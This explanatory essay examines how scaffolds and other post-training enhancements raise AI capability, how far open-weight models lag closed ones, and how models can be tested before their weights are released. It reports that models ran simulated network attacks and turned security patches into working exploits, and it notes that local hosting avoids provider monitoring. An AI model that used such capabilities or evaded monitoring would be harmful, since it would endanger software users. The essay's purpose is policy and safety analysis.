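Davidson, Denain and colleagues argue in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that many people can improve a frontier model even though few can train one. They reviewed "post-training enhancements", which include scaffolds, tools, prompting methods, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data.

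To compare these on one scale, they ask how much extra training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. If a model trained with compute *C* does as well with the enhancement as a model trained with compute *C*′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is

*C*′ / *C*.

The LATS scaffold has a model search through possible actions, test them and reflect on failures. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. GPT-4 probably took about 10 times as much compute to train, so LATS probably improved GPT-3.5 by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem as generating a single answer.

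Most of the surveyed enhancements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They describe models from 2023 and earlier, and Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen tests that favored their new methods. Even among these models, step-by-step reasoning helped newer ones less than it helped PaLM. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agent scaffolds because a bare model can't do the tasks, so no amount of extra training compute would let it match the agent.

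Even an accurate estimate of the gain wouldn't show how far a capability spreads. Davidson and colleagues note that one could also define the gain as the compute a developer saves by training a smaller model and adding the enhancement. This definition measures the access effect, and it gives the same figure as the first only if the enhancement works equally well at both model sizes. GPT-J's results with Toolformer imply a gain of more than 20 on several benchmarks, but Toolformer barely helped the smallest models.

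Davidson and colleagues say that larger models often benefit more, but their argument is about who can apply an enhancement. A small firm can build a scaffold around a frontier model that it rents over the internet. The capability then spreads to paying customers, but the model's developer can still monitor requests and block dangerous uses.

### The case for concentration

Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to concentrate the AI industry. They accept that good, cheap scaffolds could instead let inexpensive models reduce the advantage of frontier models, but they think this is less likely.

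The paper's argument starts from a suspicion, which its data can't confirm, that scaffolds help expensive models more than cheap ones. If so, scaffolds raise the return on training expensive models. The coding experiments support the suspicion for writing large programs, but much less for fixing bugs.

They also expect scaffolds to become expensive, because firms will use compute to optimize them and long tasks will involve complicated groups of models. A high design cost would keep competitors out only while the design stays secret. A high running cost would hinder small users for longer, because they would pay it on every task.

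They label as speculation the part of the argument about the advantage a company may get from developing its model and scaffold together. They compare this with Apple's ability to favor its own apps in its App Store. Li and colleagues' tests gave only mixed support for such an advantage.

Joint training would also change how much others can gain from a leak. If a scaffold suits only one model, a thief needs both the scaffold and that model's weights to get their full performance. A leaked scaffold that works with any model could improve many models at once.

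Strong models can also help spread capability by writing scaffolds for weak ones, as they did for GPT-5.4-mini. The strong model has to write the scaffold only once, and anyone can then run the weak model in it.

### One scaffold, three models

Access to AI capability can widen even as capability becomes more concentrated. Suppose a frontier model, a large open-weight model and a small model on a laptop all switch from a bare loop to the same published scaffold. The invented scores below show how each model would do under three different patterns of gains.

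| | Frontier model | Large open-weight model | Small local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Scaffold, if weaker models gain more | 75% | 62% | 40% |
| Scaffold, if stronger models gain more | 85% | 58% | 20% |
| Scaffold, if the middle model gains most | 74% | 66% | 22% |

If weaker models gain more, the frontier model's lead over the open-weight model shrinks from 20 points to 13, and its lead over the small model from 50 to 35. If stronger models gain more, those leads grow to 27 and 65.

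If the middle model gains most, the open-weight model comes within 8 points of the frontier, but the small model falls further behind both. A study of the top two models would conclude that the scaffold spreads capability, while people with only a laptop would hardly benefit. (Each of these gaps changes in the same direction in log-odds.)

Suppose a model becomes useful for some job, or for some kind of attack, once it succeeds 55% of the time. In the bare loop, only the frontier model succeeds that often. With the scaffold, the open-weight model does too under all three patterns, even the one in which it falls further behind the frontier model.

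Whether the gap between models or their absolute level of capability matters more depends on the use. Pilz and colleagues point out that in direct competition, such as trading, a small lead can bring outsized rewards. For misuse, it matters most whether a model is good enough to do harm. Defenders may benefit from having a better model, for example by finding software flaws first, but Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favor the attacker.

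The example also assumes that everyone gets the scaffold. If the frontier company kept it private, its lead over the open-weight model would grow under every pattern, to 25 points in the case where weaker models would have gained more. Publishing the scaffold therefore helps others most when it works well with weak models.

### How long do open-weight models take to catch up?

A scaffold that does nothing for today's open-weight models may still help later ones. Suppose it adds 15 points to any model that scores at least 60% in a bare loop, and nothing to the rest. The frontier model in the example rises to 85%, and the open-weight model stays at 50%. When a later open-weight model reaches 60% in a bare loop, the same scaffold takes it to 75%. Users of open-weight models then go from 50% to 75%, a 25-point gain, although the new model is only 10 points better without the scaffold.

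The length of the wait depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared them on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher.

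The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covers only cyber skills, reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as frontier closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. In the institute's 2025 tests, the lag was 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes two newer estimates of about 7 months.

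| Estimate | What the models had to do | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many kinds of benchmark | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | A 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

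Epoch AI's May analysis and AISI's report don't name the scaffolds behind their scores. AISI set token limits of 2.5 million per attempt on the short tasks and 100 million on the simulated attack. It didn't tune its setup for particular open-weight models, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Epoch AI thinks it may have underestimated the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models. With the best scaffold for each model, the lags could be shorter or longer.

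In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such stalls come from a lack of cyber skill or from difficulty sustaining a long plan. If the problem is planning, a better scaffold might shorten the lag behind closed models without any change to the model itself.

Low prices also make some scaffolds more practical with open-weight models. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run would pay for about 71 DeepSeek runs. When success is easy to check, a scaffold could use the extra runs to retry a task, although retrying wouldn't help if the task includes a step the model can never complete.

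A short lag doesn't mean that open-weight models are close to today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

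If a scaffold needs a certain level of ability, a model's distance from the current frontier matters less than how long after frontier models it reaches that level. A lagging model can also be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

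### Models that run on a laptop

The best open-weight models are often far too large for a personal computer. At 4 bits per parameter, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up about 200 gigabytes of memory, which requires server hardware. A 35-billion-parameter model takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. A 4-billion-parameter model needs only about 2 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has available.

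Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. The lag may be longer for agent work. On Epoch AI's general index, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scores 144.9, less than 2 points below the large open-weight model GLM-5. But on the command-line tasks in *Self-Harness*, Qwen trailed GLM-5 by 28 points, or by 20 with an improved scaffold.

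If a scaffold works only with models at the current frontier level, people who use large open-weight models might wait four to seven months for it to become useful. Those with a good graphics card might wait a year or more, and laptop users probably longer. Training small models to use the scaffold could shorten the wait.

People without a server can rent a large open-weight model from a hosting company. This makes the model's benefits widely available at low cost, but the host could monitor what its customers do. Someone who wants to avoid all monitoring has to buy server hardware or settle for a smaller model. How much scaffolding helps weak models matters more for those who use the smaller model.

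### Testing a model before releasing its weights

If a new scaffold makes a closed model dangerous, its developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI stresses that developers permanently lose these options after an open-weight release. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. People also keep building better scaffolds for the same weights.

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound. Gundlach and colleagues similarly advise measuring a system's maximum capability by testing it in several scaffolds and taking the best score.

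At least one of those scaffolds should accept the tool-call format the model learned in training, since a capable model can fail when the format is wrong. Another should retry until a check passes. A strong model could also write a scaffold for the specific task, as a determined user might. The report should include how much work went into each scaffold, because a low score after an hour of tuning is weak evidence of safety.

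The best of several noisy scores will be too high on average. With five equally good scaffolds and a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the excess is about 1.7 points. Rerunning the best scaffold removes this bias. Before a permanent release, a small overestimate is less serious than missing a dangerous capability.

To allow for later scaffolds, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures take effect before the model reaches the level considered dangerous. In a 2023 policy that they cite, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts. A low threshold makes sense because a user can keep retrying until an attempt succeeds. Nobody knows how large the buffer should be, because it depends on how much capability future scaffolds could add.

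Testing a current frontier model in the same scaffolds would give some indication of which ones will help later open-weight models. If a scaffold helps the frontier model a lot but the open-weight model hardly at all, its developers should expect a later open-weight model to benefit from it, perhaps within months. They could then plan stricter tests for the next release, and defenders would know which capability to prepare for.

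Governments can't detect a new scaffold by overseeing large training runs, because building one takes little compute. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the biggest developers still addresses the most severe risks for a time, because dangerous capabilities will probably appear in their models first. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it doesn't yet cover open ones.
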